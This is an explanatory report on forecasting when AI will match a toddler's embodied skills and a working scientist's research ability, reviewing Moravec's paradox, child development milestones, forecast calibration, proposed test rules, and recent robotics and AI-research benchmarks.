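# Forecasting when AI will match a toddler's physical skills and a scientist's research ability

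## What exactly is being forecast?

The forecasts in this report estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will match two human abilities. The first is a toddler's embodied competence, which means perceiving, moving and handling objects through a body, in places and with objects that nobody prepared in advance. The second is scientist-level research ability, which means doing a research scientist's whole job, from choosing a question to defending a result, as well as a working professional does it. Almost every child learns the toddler's skills without lessons, while the few adults who acquire the scientist's have usually spent twenty years in classrooms and laboratories.

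People develop physical skills long before they can do research, but much of AI's progress has come in the opposite order. This is the main reason to ask about the two abilities together, since a single date for "human-level AI" would hide the gap between them. The abilities also overlap. Much research involves handling pipettes and other lab instruments, so a machine with a scientist's judgement but no usable hands would need someone else to do that work.

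### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but hard or perhaps impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. People now use the term "Moravec's paradox" for the idea that tasks easy for children can be hard for machines, and vice versa.

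Part of the explanation is about computation. A digital computer does arithmetic with very few switching operations. Moravec (2000) pointed out in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that a person doing sums by hand uses tens of billions of neurons that evolved for seeing and moving, and gets through only about one digit a second. Even a 1950s computer was much faster. Seeing requires far more computation than arithmetic. Moravec estimated that the retina alone makes about ten million detections of edges and motion every second, and that a robot's computer would need a few hundred instructions to copy each one, or more than 1,000 million instructions per second in total. For decades the computers in robotics laboratories ran at about one million instructions per second.

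The rest of the explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been finding food and escaping danger for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, made this argument more precise. The human genome holds around 400 megabytes, far too little to specify the strengths of some 100 trillion connections in the brain, so natural selection cannot have encoded a person's skills directly. It could only shape how the brain learns, and the pressure was greatest for skills both ancient and vital to survival, which are mostly perception and movement. AI developers can compensate for poorer learning methods with more data and computing power, as they have for language, a recent skill with an enormous supply of text. Erdil argues that the pattern surprises people because walking looks easy when nearly everyone does it about equally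 well, while mathematics looks hard when one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. Erdil predicted that AI would automate the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has tested it and that the usual examples are a skewed sample. Some tasks, such as judging an image's brightness, are easy for both people and machines, and others, such as predicting hit songs, are hard for both. AI researchers find these tasks uninteresting, so they discuss the remaining ones, which are necessarily easy for one and hard for the other. Recognising objects in photographs was a stock example of what machines could not do until deep learning (the training of many-layered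 neural networks) made it possible around 2012. The early successes in reasoning came in closed domains like chess, where the rules are complete and a program can find out at once whether it has won.

The sampling objection works well against the paradox as a law about all tasks, but less well against a comparison of two abilities chosen in advance. In that case, though, the paradox has to rest on arguments like Erdil's, which Erdil calls speculative. Even if those arguments are right, we could infer from them only which ability AI will match first, not when. The point about closed domains is more useful for forecasting, because only some parts of research resemble chess.

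### What a toddler can do

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes checklists of what at least 75% of children do by each age, starting with *Your baby at 2 months*. *Neural Marker of Habituation at 5 Months of Age* (Katus, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2022) reviews the laboratory studies of imitation that provide the best age estimates for learning by watching. Together, the checklists and studies give a rough timetable for four components of embodied competence.

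| Component | What the child does | Age in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Takes a few steps alone | 15 | CDC |
| | Walks without holding on; climbs on and off a couch | 18 | CDC |
| | Runs; walks up a few stairs | 24 | CDC |
| Grasping | Picks up bits of food between thumb and finger | 12 | CDC |
| | Stacks two small objects | 15 | CDC |
| | Holds a container in one hand and takes off the lid with the other | 24 | CDC |
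| Expecting how objects behave | Looks for a dropped spoon or toy that is out of sight | 9 | CDC |
| | Looks for a toy after seeing someone hide it | 12 | CDC |
| Learning from a showing | Copies a new action after one to three demonstrations | 9 | Katus and colleagues |
| | Copies it with an object of a different colour and shape | 18 | Katus and colleagues |

*How Do You Learn to Walk?*, a study of infants aged 12 to 19 months at free play, recorded an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, or roughly one fall every 140 steps. The infants walked in short bursts along irregular paths, unlike a straight walk down a laboratory corridor. A robot that matches them can be unsteady, but it has to cope with a messy floor, fall without breaking, and get up again.

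For grasping too, the checklist items matter less than the range of things a child can do with their hands. Adolph and Robinson, in *Motor Development*, a handbook chapter from 2015, describe 18-month-olds who pound pegs, pet cats and pinch tiny bites of cracker, often while walking, talking and looking around. Robots of the time could perform particular tasks in particular surroundings, but they couldn't adapt each movement to the situation as toddlers do, even with unfamiliar objects.

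Learning from a showing is perhaps the most striking item. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, sat 30 children, on average under 17 months old, in front of a lamp. An experimenter leaned forward and switched it on with the forehead, three times in about 20 seconds, then took it away. Nearly half an hour later the children got to touch the lamp for the first time, and half of them used their foreheads. None of the eight children in a comparison group, who had seen no demonstration, did so. (Half of them did not copy, of course, and a test for robots should remember that real toddlers fail quite often.)

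### What a scientist does

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines the automation of scientific research as doing the whole process, from generating hypotheses to designing and carrying out experiments, at or above the level of a human expert. That process has at least five parts.

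A biologist who wants to know why some bacteria survive an antibiotic that kills their neighbours must first choose which of a hundred possible mechanisms is worth two years of work. She then designs a study, deciding what to compare, how many cultures to grow, and which result would prove her wrong. To run it, she grows the cultures, maintains the equipment, and watches for signs of trouble, such as plates that smell odd. She then analyses the measurements to produce an estimate and its margin of error. Finally, she judges whether the result is real, new and important, and whether she can defend it to sceptical reviewers.

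Researchers can check some of this work quickly and reliably. They can run tests on a statistical program, and a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line. A system can practise such verifiable tasks millions of times with instant feedback. There is no comparable check for choosing a research question, and it may take ten years to learn whether the choice was wise. AI as Normal Technology suggests that a shortage of such checks may limit machine reasoning in open-ended fields more than anything about biology does. If so, a system could become superb at analysis while remaining mediocre at choosing problems. Whether it had reached scientist-level research ability would then depend on how much of the job the forecaster meant to include.

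Definitions of a scientist's research ability differ on whether it includes carrying out experiments. Sarma and colleagues include it. FutureHouse, a nonprofit they describe, aims for an AI scientist that *directs* experiments and leaves the pipetting to people or other machines. If carrying out experiments counts, scientist-level ability in biology also requires many of a toddler's physical skills, so it could not arrive first. Definitions also differ on which scientist the AI must match. The standard for the Nobel Turing Challenge, another target in the same report, is discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, which nearly all working scientists fail to meet.

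### How the wording moves the date

In January 2026 the engineer Erik Nieves, who runs Plus One Robotics, said in Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* that robots have the motor skills of a toddler stacking blocks. He meant it as a complaint, because robot hands lack motors small enough to put in every knuckle, and using them is like tying a shoe in an oven mitt. But the CDC lists stacking two small objects among its milestones for 15 months, so someone who took block-stacking as the standard could say robots have already met it. Adolph and Robinson had used "toddler" for a standard that the world's most sophisticated robots came nowhere near. Both uses are reasonable, so a forecast of "toddler-level" skill is ambiguous unless it specifies the standard.

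Even researchers who specialise in children's walking define its start differently. According to the review *Can slow and (un)steady still win the race?*, most studies date independent walking from five unsupported steps in a row, while others use anything from three to ten steps, or a distance of five metres. The date recorded for the same child therefore depends on the study's definition. For machines, different definitions can shift the date by years or decades.

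The forecast depends heavily on whether one success is enough. If a robot completes nine chores out of ten, and its failures are independent, it gets through ten in a row only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A robot that completes 99 out of 100 gets through ten in a row about 90% of the time. Either robot, or a much worse one, could produce a single video of a folded shirt. Moravec encountered this problem with commercial robots in the 1990s. The best experimental robots could sometimes navigate office hallways for days without getting confused, but customers wanted six months. They returned machines that had worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Toddlers, who fall 17 times an hour, would do far worse by that standard. A robot can therefore match a toddler and still be too unreliable to sell, so anyone who treats a forecast of toddler-level skill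 as a forecast of saleable robots will expect products too soon.

The setting also matters, for infants as well as robots. Katus and colleagues report that six-month-olds who watch an action in a laboratory cannot reproduce it at home, but that infants can from 12 months. A robot that clears a table in its developer's test kitchen has shown a six-month-old's level of generality, however dexterous it is. Clearing the table in any home requires what engineers call zero-shot generalisation, which is success with new tasks, objects or places without further training on them.

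Forecasts also differ in whether they predict when an ability will exist or when people will use it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. In the first, a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, companies put it into widely used products. In the third, measurable effects appear in the economy. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Both milestones in this report belong to the first stage. A toddler-level robot that only one laboratory had would count, provided it worked in other people's homes, and so would an AI scientist that its maker never sold.

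The scope of the forecast may matter most. A system could match working mathematicians long before it matches ecologists, who must wait for seasons. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for two milestones that sound nearly the same: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Reading a forecast

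A forecast date can be stated the way we might state the age at which children first walk, as a range with probabilities rather than a single day. *The Impact of Different Periods of Walking Experience on Kinematic Gait Parameters* puts the first unsupported steps between about 8.2 and 17.6 months, the 1st and 99th percentiles. This means 98% of children start within that range, 1% start earlier and 1% start later.

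A forecast of an AI milestone has the same form, but its percentages express how strongly a forecaster believes something rather than how often it happens, because millions of children learn to walk while the milestone will happen once or not at all. If *T* is the unknown date, a complete forecast gives, for every year *t*, the probability that *T* falls in or before *t*. This cumulative probability never falls as *t* increases. The median is the year when it reaches 50%. An interval is a range of dates with a probability attached, and the usual 80% interval runs from the year when the cumulative probability reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%.

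Here is an imaginary forecast for some milestone.

| By the end of | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% |
| 2029 | 10% |
| 2032 | 30% |
| 2036 | 50% |
| 2045 | 75% |
| 2060 | 90% |
| 2100 | 94% |

The median is 2036 and the 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2060. Subtracting the cumulative probability at one date from that at a later date gives the probability that the event happens between them. For example, the probability for the four years from 2033 to 2036 is 20%. The interval is lopsided, with seven years before the median and 24 after it. This is common because a future event cannot happen before today, but there is no limit to how late it can happen.

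The last row stops at 94% because the forecaster gives a 6% probability that the milestone arrives after 2100 or never. Suppose the forecaster raises this share to 15% and shrinks everything else in proportion. The probability for 2036 drops to about 45%, which moves the median to around 2038. The probability for 2100 drops to 85%, below the 90% that marks the upper end of the 80% interval, so the table can no longer show that end. A forecaster who quotes a median "assuming it happens by 2100" leaves out the 15% and gets roughly 2035. The same beliefs can therefore produce two medians three years apart, and readers seldom learn which one they are seeing.

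The standard way to check whether such percentages deserve trust is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur, and about four-fifths of the forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true date. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If the imaginary milestone arrives in 2065, outside the interval, the forecaster may have been overconfident, or this may be one of the misses that an 80% interval allows. Checking calibration takes many finished questions, and Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters of general AI have hardly any. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a good record on short, well-specified questions, but that does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

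A forecast also can't be scored without resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened. In 2000 Moravec thought that "perhaps by 2010" there would be person-sized robots that could be programmed for almost any simple chore. No such robots appeared, but "perhaps" could mean 30% or 80%, so the miss is weak evidence about Moravec's calibration. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* does better, giving probabilities by date that AI will complete particular pieces of one researcher's work. A task counts as complete when the product is good enough for that researcher to want to use it. This rule is clear, but only that researcher can apply it.

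Strict rules also have a drawback. Platforms need criteria that strangers can verify, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the milestone being forecast, which makes it easier to reach and probably makes the forecast dates earlier than those for the broader idea. A rule that keeps most of the broader idea has to be long and expensive to test.

### A rule for each milestone

The toddler rule, then, could read as follows.

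> A robot matches a toddler's physical skills on the day an independent organisation publishes results showing that it passed the following test. The testers choose ten ordinary homes that the developer has never entered and fifty household objects. In each home, the robot does four things: (1) crosses a cluttered floor, climbs a few stairs and gets up unaided after a fall; (2) picks up the objects and puts them where the testers ask; (3) finds things it has seen the testers drop or hide; and (4) repeats new actions, each after one short demonstration and a half-hour wait, using an object of a different colour and shape from the one demonstrated. Nobody steers the robot remotely, retrains it or repairs it during the test. To pass, it must succeed in each part at least as often as a group of twenty two-year-olds attempting the same trials, and take no more than twice as long.

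The comparison with real children keeps the standard from rising above what toddlers can do. The time limit is needed because robots can be very slow. Moravec recounts that around 1980 a wheeled robot at Stanford, navigating an obstacle course by sight, took five hours to cover 30 metres. The rule does not require legs, so a wheeled machine may pass if it can manage the stairs.

For the scientist rule, the comparison has to be with professionals.

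> An AI system has scientist-level research ability on the day an independent organisation publishes a trial in which it meets these conditions. In each of five fields (mathematics, computer science, chemistry, cell biology and ecology), the system and at least twenty working scientists do research for a year on equal budgets that include computing costs. The system chooses its own questions, designs the studies, analyses the data, writes the papers and answers the reviewers. It may instruct human technicians, who do the physical work and give no scientific advice. Specialists compare the papers in pairs without knowing who wrote them, and in every field they prefer the system's paper at least half the time. When other laboratories repeat the work, they confirm the system's findings as often as the scientists' findings.

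Having technicians do the physical lab work keeps the two milestones separate. Without them, a system could fail in chemistry because it couldn't handle the equipment, and the scientist rule would partly measure robotics. Requiring a system to pass in all five fields is a strict standard, so a forecaster might reasonably add a separate distribution for when a system first passes in any one field. That date can't be later than the date for all five, and it could be much earlier.

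Both rules give the date of a published test, which will come after the ability itself. For the scientist rule the lag is at least a year, because the trial takes a year. A system that was good enough on 1 January 2030 could not pass before 2031, and it would pass later still if the trial were delayed for lack of money to pay the hundred competing scientists.

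## How close are robots to a small child's physical skills?

Nobody appears to have tested a robot and a group of two-year-olds on the same tasks, so there is no direct result for the toddler rule yet. Most of the evidence comes from companies that film their robots doing adult chores and score the trials themselves. These chores are a poor test of the rule because no one expects a two-year-old to fold towels, and a robot can beat a toddler at a chore it has practised for hours while being worse at nearly everything else. The most useful tests therefore give robots unfamiliar homes, objects and tasks, because toddlers deal with unfamiliar things all day.

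### Where robots already work

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on autonomous robots in 2026 and sorted fourteen tasks into five stages. The review excludes machines that follow a script or a remote operator, including most industrial robots.

| Stage | Meaning | Handling objects | Moving around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | |
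| Significant limits in lab | Robots have the individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
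| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items | Underwater inspection |

Robots are in real use for all three tasks that consist of moving around, but for only one of the eleven that involve handling objects. Moving around requires less precision. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

Warehouse picking is the only handling task that robots do in production, and there a company can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, moves items as different as books and bags of Skittles at close to human speed. It works in an area closed to people and signals for help when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse systems of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Vulcan surely grasps objects more reliably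 than any two-year-old, but it can't go and find a toy in the next room.

Epoch AI concludes that the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new tasks and settings with at most a little retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot doing one task in the setting where its developers trained it, and Epoch AI advises readers to assume no transfer unless a test demonstrates it. Robots also typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but this matters less because a robot can work unattended, for example folding the laundry while its owner is out.

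Among the household tasks, only laundry and tidying had good evidence that robots' skills carry over to unfamiliar settings, much of it from the startup Physical Intelligence. One of the company's models trained on data from about 104 homes and then tidied bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it often failed on the first try. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Epoch AI found no tests of subtler changes, such as a nearly full dishwasher or food dried onto a plate.

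### Why sprinting and dancing are easier

Most people have seen robots performing athletic feats. In August 2026 more than 2,000 humanoid robots competed at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly at* (2026). The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported that the winner ran the 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. A year earlier the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that two robots had already beaten Bolt's time on the first day and then crashed into a padded wall.

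Some athletic robots also have a human operator. The Robot Report noted that people manually operated the Unitree robots that won the 400 and 1,500 metres in 2025.

Even a fully autonomous sprint is little evidence that a robot can handle objects. A running robot mostly has to predict the movements of its own body because, as the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." Engineers can simulate a body on a floor well enough to train a robot in simulation. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and movement that learned entirely this way, from over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. Objects such as pillows, bags of crisps and glasses of water are harder to simulate because they all behave differently when a hand closes on them.

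The obstacle race in Beijing came closer to what toddlers do. The winner covered 400 metres in 4 minutes 11 seconds, as Zhang and Chen (2026) reported in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*. That is an average of 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walking pace for an adult. A different robot ran the same distance on the flat in 45.66 seconds, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*. An engineer from the centre behind the obstacle race's winning team said the hardest part was controlling the whole body in response to what the robot perceives. The engineer added that falls are normal in competition and that the robots train to get up quickly. Walking is therefore the toddler skill that robots are closest to matching, although a racecourse is less cluttered than most homes.

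### The Humanoid Olympics

The roboticist Benjie Holson was disappointed by the first robot games in 2025, because people mostly want robots that do chores. That September, his *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) set fifteen chores, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs. Each entry had to be an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

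Holson picked chores he expected the usual training method to fail at. In that method, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. The resulting robots generally had no sense of touch, little control over individual fingers, and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 cm. That is enough to fold a towel, but turning a key or spreading peanut butter seemed to need much more. Holson expected most of the medals to take months and the hardest a year or more, and thought hanging up a dress shirt was 3 to 10 years away.

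Physical Intelligence completed ten of the fifteen tasks in about three and a half months. The company reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that the tasks its robots completed included going through a self-closing door, unlocking a lock, making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. The robots also peeled an orange, but broke the rules by using a metal tool. Some accounts count the orange and give the total as eleven. The dress shirt task was physically impossible because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

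The average success rate, by the company's own scoring, was 52%. Understanding AI reported that the robot took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. For most tasks the company collected less than nine hours of data. The sock task took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. The company also trained a comparison model on the same tasks, starting from an ordinary model of images and text that had never learned to control a robot, and it completed none of them. Broad robot training clearly helped, but each task still needed its own training data.

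In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras could do. A robot with a camera on its wrist can watch its rubber fingertips bend and the bread squash under the knife, and judge from this how hard it is pressing. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. A two-year-old who can pull off one sock can usually pull off another, but Holson warned that the same robot might fail with a different sock, table or lighting.

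When Holson published a second set of challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* (2026) that January, four from the first set were still unclaimed: a self-closing push door, the dress shirt, the orange without tools, and a one-handed version of the key task. In April, the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed the orange challenge. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), its robot used only its hands and was 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's.

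The second set is much harder. It includes catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, sorting a poker hand and putting a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes. In early September 2026, more than seven months after Holson announced these tasks, Understanding AI reported no known solution to any of them, and nobody seems to have announced one since. This doesn't mean robots have failed a toddler's test, because separating an egg yolk, another of the tasks, is hard even for many adults.

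Holson chose one task, opening a granola bar, because his wife, who teaches preschool, said small children need help with snack packaging. He wrote that robots now seem to have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer." That is a fair description of their hands after training, but it leaves out how much training each new manual task requires.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

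The best test of transfer so far comes from Figure, which makes humanoid robots. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and posted four hours of video of its robot working in them. The robot ran Helix 2.5, a robot foundation model, which is a neural network that learns from broad data before its developers adapt it to particular tasks. Helix 2.5 first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour.

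The robot had three chores: putting away toys in a living room, making a bed, and folding towels. 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, set out the rules, which were strict:

- In the living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys.
- On the bed, it had to bring the pillows and the corners of the quilt to the top third and leave the quilt flat.
- Each towel had to end up fully folded and in the basket.
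- There was no credit for a partial job, and a single safety intervention by a human made the trial a failure.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, as 爱范儿 (Ifanr) reported in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure ran the same test on a second model with the same design and training on the three chores, but without the human-behaviour data, and it succeeded only 9% of the time. Since nothing else differed, the human data must account for nearly all of the gap.

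The 56% is "zero-shot" only in a limited sense, because the robot had learned the three chores in other homes. Figure had gathered no data in the 30 test homes, and it checked that the toys, towels and bedding were absent from the data for the chores. The test therefore shows transfer to new places and objects, but it did not test new chores. The earlier Helix 02 needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate in homes it had never entered, with half as much data for the chores.

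If the 420 trials were independent, the 56% result would have a margin of sampling error of about five percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because trials in the same home share its furniture and lighting, and 30 Bay Area homes don't represent homes worldwide. Figure also designed, ran and scored the test itself, and no outside group has repeated it. Ifanr describes the evaluation as blind, which should have reduced bias in the comparison between the two models.

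智东西 (Zhidongxi) reported in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) that the robot in the videos tidied a room in about a minute and a half but needed more than five minutes to fold four towels. When its first grab at the last toy failed, the robot tried again from another angle.

Under the toddler rule, this test would count as partial evidence of whether robots can pick things up and put them where someone asks. It is hard to say whether 56% beats a two-year-old. Two-year-olds probably often fail to put away all 15 toys when asked, but seldom because they lack the dexterity.

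### Learning from one demonstration

Toddlers are furthest ahead of robots in learning new actions. Half of the infants in the forehead-and-lamp experiment learned the action after seeing it three times, whereas the robot that turned a sock inside out needed 176 examples.

Two companies say they have closed much of this gap. According to Understanding AI, the startup Generalist announced on 20 August 2026 that its latest model could complete a new task after one human demonstration. About a week later, Skild AI said its S1 model could do the same from a single video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. If these claims hold up generally, they matter more for the toddler milestone than sprinting or folding towels, because a robot that learns from one demonstration doesn't need hours of data for every chore.

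These claims are hard to assess, however, because Understanding AI gives no success rates and their significance depends on what counts as a new task. A model that has already learned to open hundreds of boxes may need a demonstration only to identify which box to open, while the infants had probably never seen anyone operate a switch with their forehead. The form of the demonstration also matters. If a person guides the robot's arms, the robot gets the exact movements, whereas a child has to work out how an adult's movements correspond to those of a much smaller body.

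A robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip may still have difficulty with a backpack that has buckles, an example given by Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive. According to Understanding AI, it is unclear whether current robots could handle that change. Florence considers changes of background basically solved, at least for his own company. At a trade show in March 2026, Generalist's robot packed a phone into its box and took it out again without any training in the hall. Roboticists were impressed, partly because a change in lighting alone had ruined many earlier demonstrations.

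The toddler rule's half-hour wait may itself be a problem. Understanding AI reported that Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes of what it has done by compressing its observations into text.

### Reliability over many steps

Robots can be very reliable when their surroundings hardly change, for example when they fold laundry without having to find it in an unfamiliar house. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 3 December 2026) describes an 18-hour shift at an industrial laundry in France, where a purpose-built robot from the startup Gobano Robotics pulled white towels from a heap and folded them. The company claims a 99.5% success rate at 68% of a human worker's output. This was a modest advance on a DYNA Robotics machine already included in Epoch AI's review, which folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4%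 success rate.

Useful work takes many steps, and if failures are independent, a robot that succeeds at each step with probability *p* will complete *n* steps in a row with probability *p*^*n*. At a 56% success rate per chore, it would finish three chores in a row about 18% of the time (0.56^3).

By the same formula, a robot needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/20), or about 99.95%, on each step to finish 20 steps in a row 99% of the time. That is about one failure in every 2,000 steps. Gobano's robot, which succeeds on 99.5% of towels, would get through 20 towels without a failure about 90% of the time.

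The arithmetic also makes Figure's result look better. Forgetting one toy meant failing the whole living-room trial. If those trials succeeded at the overall rate of 56% and each involved 14 toys, the robot handled each toy successfully about 96% of the time (0.56^(1/14)).

In practice, failures are rarely independent, which can greatly change a robot's chance of finishing several chores in a row. Suppose a robot succeeds at 90% of chores in half of all homes and at 22% in the other half. Its average is still 56%, but its chance of finishing three in a row in a randomly chosen home is about 37%, roughly twice the 18% expected if failures were independent. The robot would be quite useful in some homes and useless in others, so a company that reported only the average would mislead customers in both.

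Recovering from mistakes helps even more. A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps gets through 20 in a row 36% of the time. If it notices every failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes all 20 steps about 95% of the time. This is why the second grab at the toy in Figure's video is encouraging, and why Gobano stresses its robot's ability to spot and correct its own errors. But retrying only helps when the mistake can be undone, as when a robot drops a toy rather than an egg. Epoch AI gives unrecoverable timing errors as one reason cooking is so hard.

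A robot could pass the toddler rule well before it reached 99.95% per step, since it only has to match two-year-olds.

The table sets the toddler skills against the best robot evidence for each.

| Toddler skill | Best robot evidence | Who scored or reported it | Still untested or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and getting up after a fall | 100 m in 8.86 seconds; 400 m with obstacles in 4 minutes 11 seconds | Race results, from Understanding AI and Zhang and Chen | Cluttered floors and stairs in unfamiliar homes |
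| Picking up varied objects | Over 99% success in warehouses | Roboticists interviewed by Epoch AI | The same reliability outside prepared places |
| Using both hands and simple tools | Ten of Holson's fifteen tasks, at 52% average success and mostly 4 to 10 times slower than people | Physical Intelligence | New objects and settings, without hours of data for each task |
| Handling unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar homes | 56% of 420 trials across three chores | Figure, as reported by Ifanr | Chores the robot has not learned; an outside test |
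| Expecting how objects behave | Searching a room for scattered toys | Figure's video, described by Zhidongxi | Looking for an object after seeing someone drop or hide it |
| Learning from a showing | A new task after one demonstration | Generalist and Skild AI, as reported by Understanding AI | Success rates; unfamiliar actions; a half-hour wait |

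## How much of a scientist's work can AI already do?

We have better evidence on AI's research ability than on robots' physical skills. A computer can check a formal proof, and several tests have set AI systems and working scientists the same tasks, which nobody appears to have done with robots and two-year-olds. But nobody seems to have run the year-long trial in the scientist rule, so we have to judge each part of the job separately, and AI's performance varies enormously from part to part. In autumn 2026, AI systems helped settle some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, while some of the newest models did no better than chance at picking the more promising of two research proposals.

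### Choosing a question

The coin-toss result comes from a test in AI safety research. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from one to five. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored the proposals again. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points and whose scorers felt confident. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers had scored higher in 60% of pairs, while another researcher would pick it in an estimated 77%.

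Guessing gives 50%, and with only 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five percentage points either way, so 60% is weak evidence of any skill. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, the model scored 69%. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. That sounds easier to correct than a general lack of judgement, but newer models haven't corrected it. In a November rerun described in Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

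The 77% figure also overstates the reliability of human judgement. The researchers' estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions and without the filter for confidence. A system could therefore do as well as a typical researcher's first impressions and still score close to chance.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests the same ability by comparing AI proposals with the papers scientists later published. Six language models were given the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, and their more than 90,000 proposals were compared with papers that appeared in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Agreement with other researchers is a doubtful measure of taste, since the best proposal might be one that nobody else thought of. But experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and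 the AI proposals trailed the papers most on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the unusual ideas were mostly bad rather than missed opportunities.

### Designing the experiments

The best model can plan experiments more efficiently than experts once someone else has chosen the problem, at least when results come back within hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight problems in AI development, in areas such as selecting training data for a language model. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent, and at least two attempted each problem. Every attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

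The main measure, the multiplier, compares the computing time the best expert needs to reach their score with the time the model needs to match it. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring speed, doubled only every 14.6 months.

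Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and automatic scoring, and they note that this may overstate progress. A biologist whose cultures take six weeks to grow gets far fewer rounds of trial and error.

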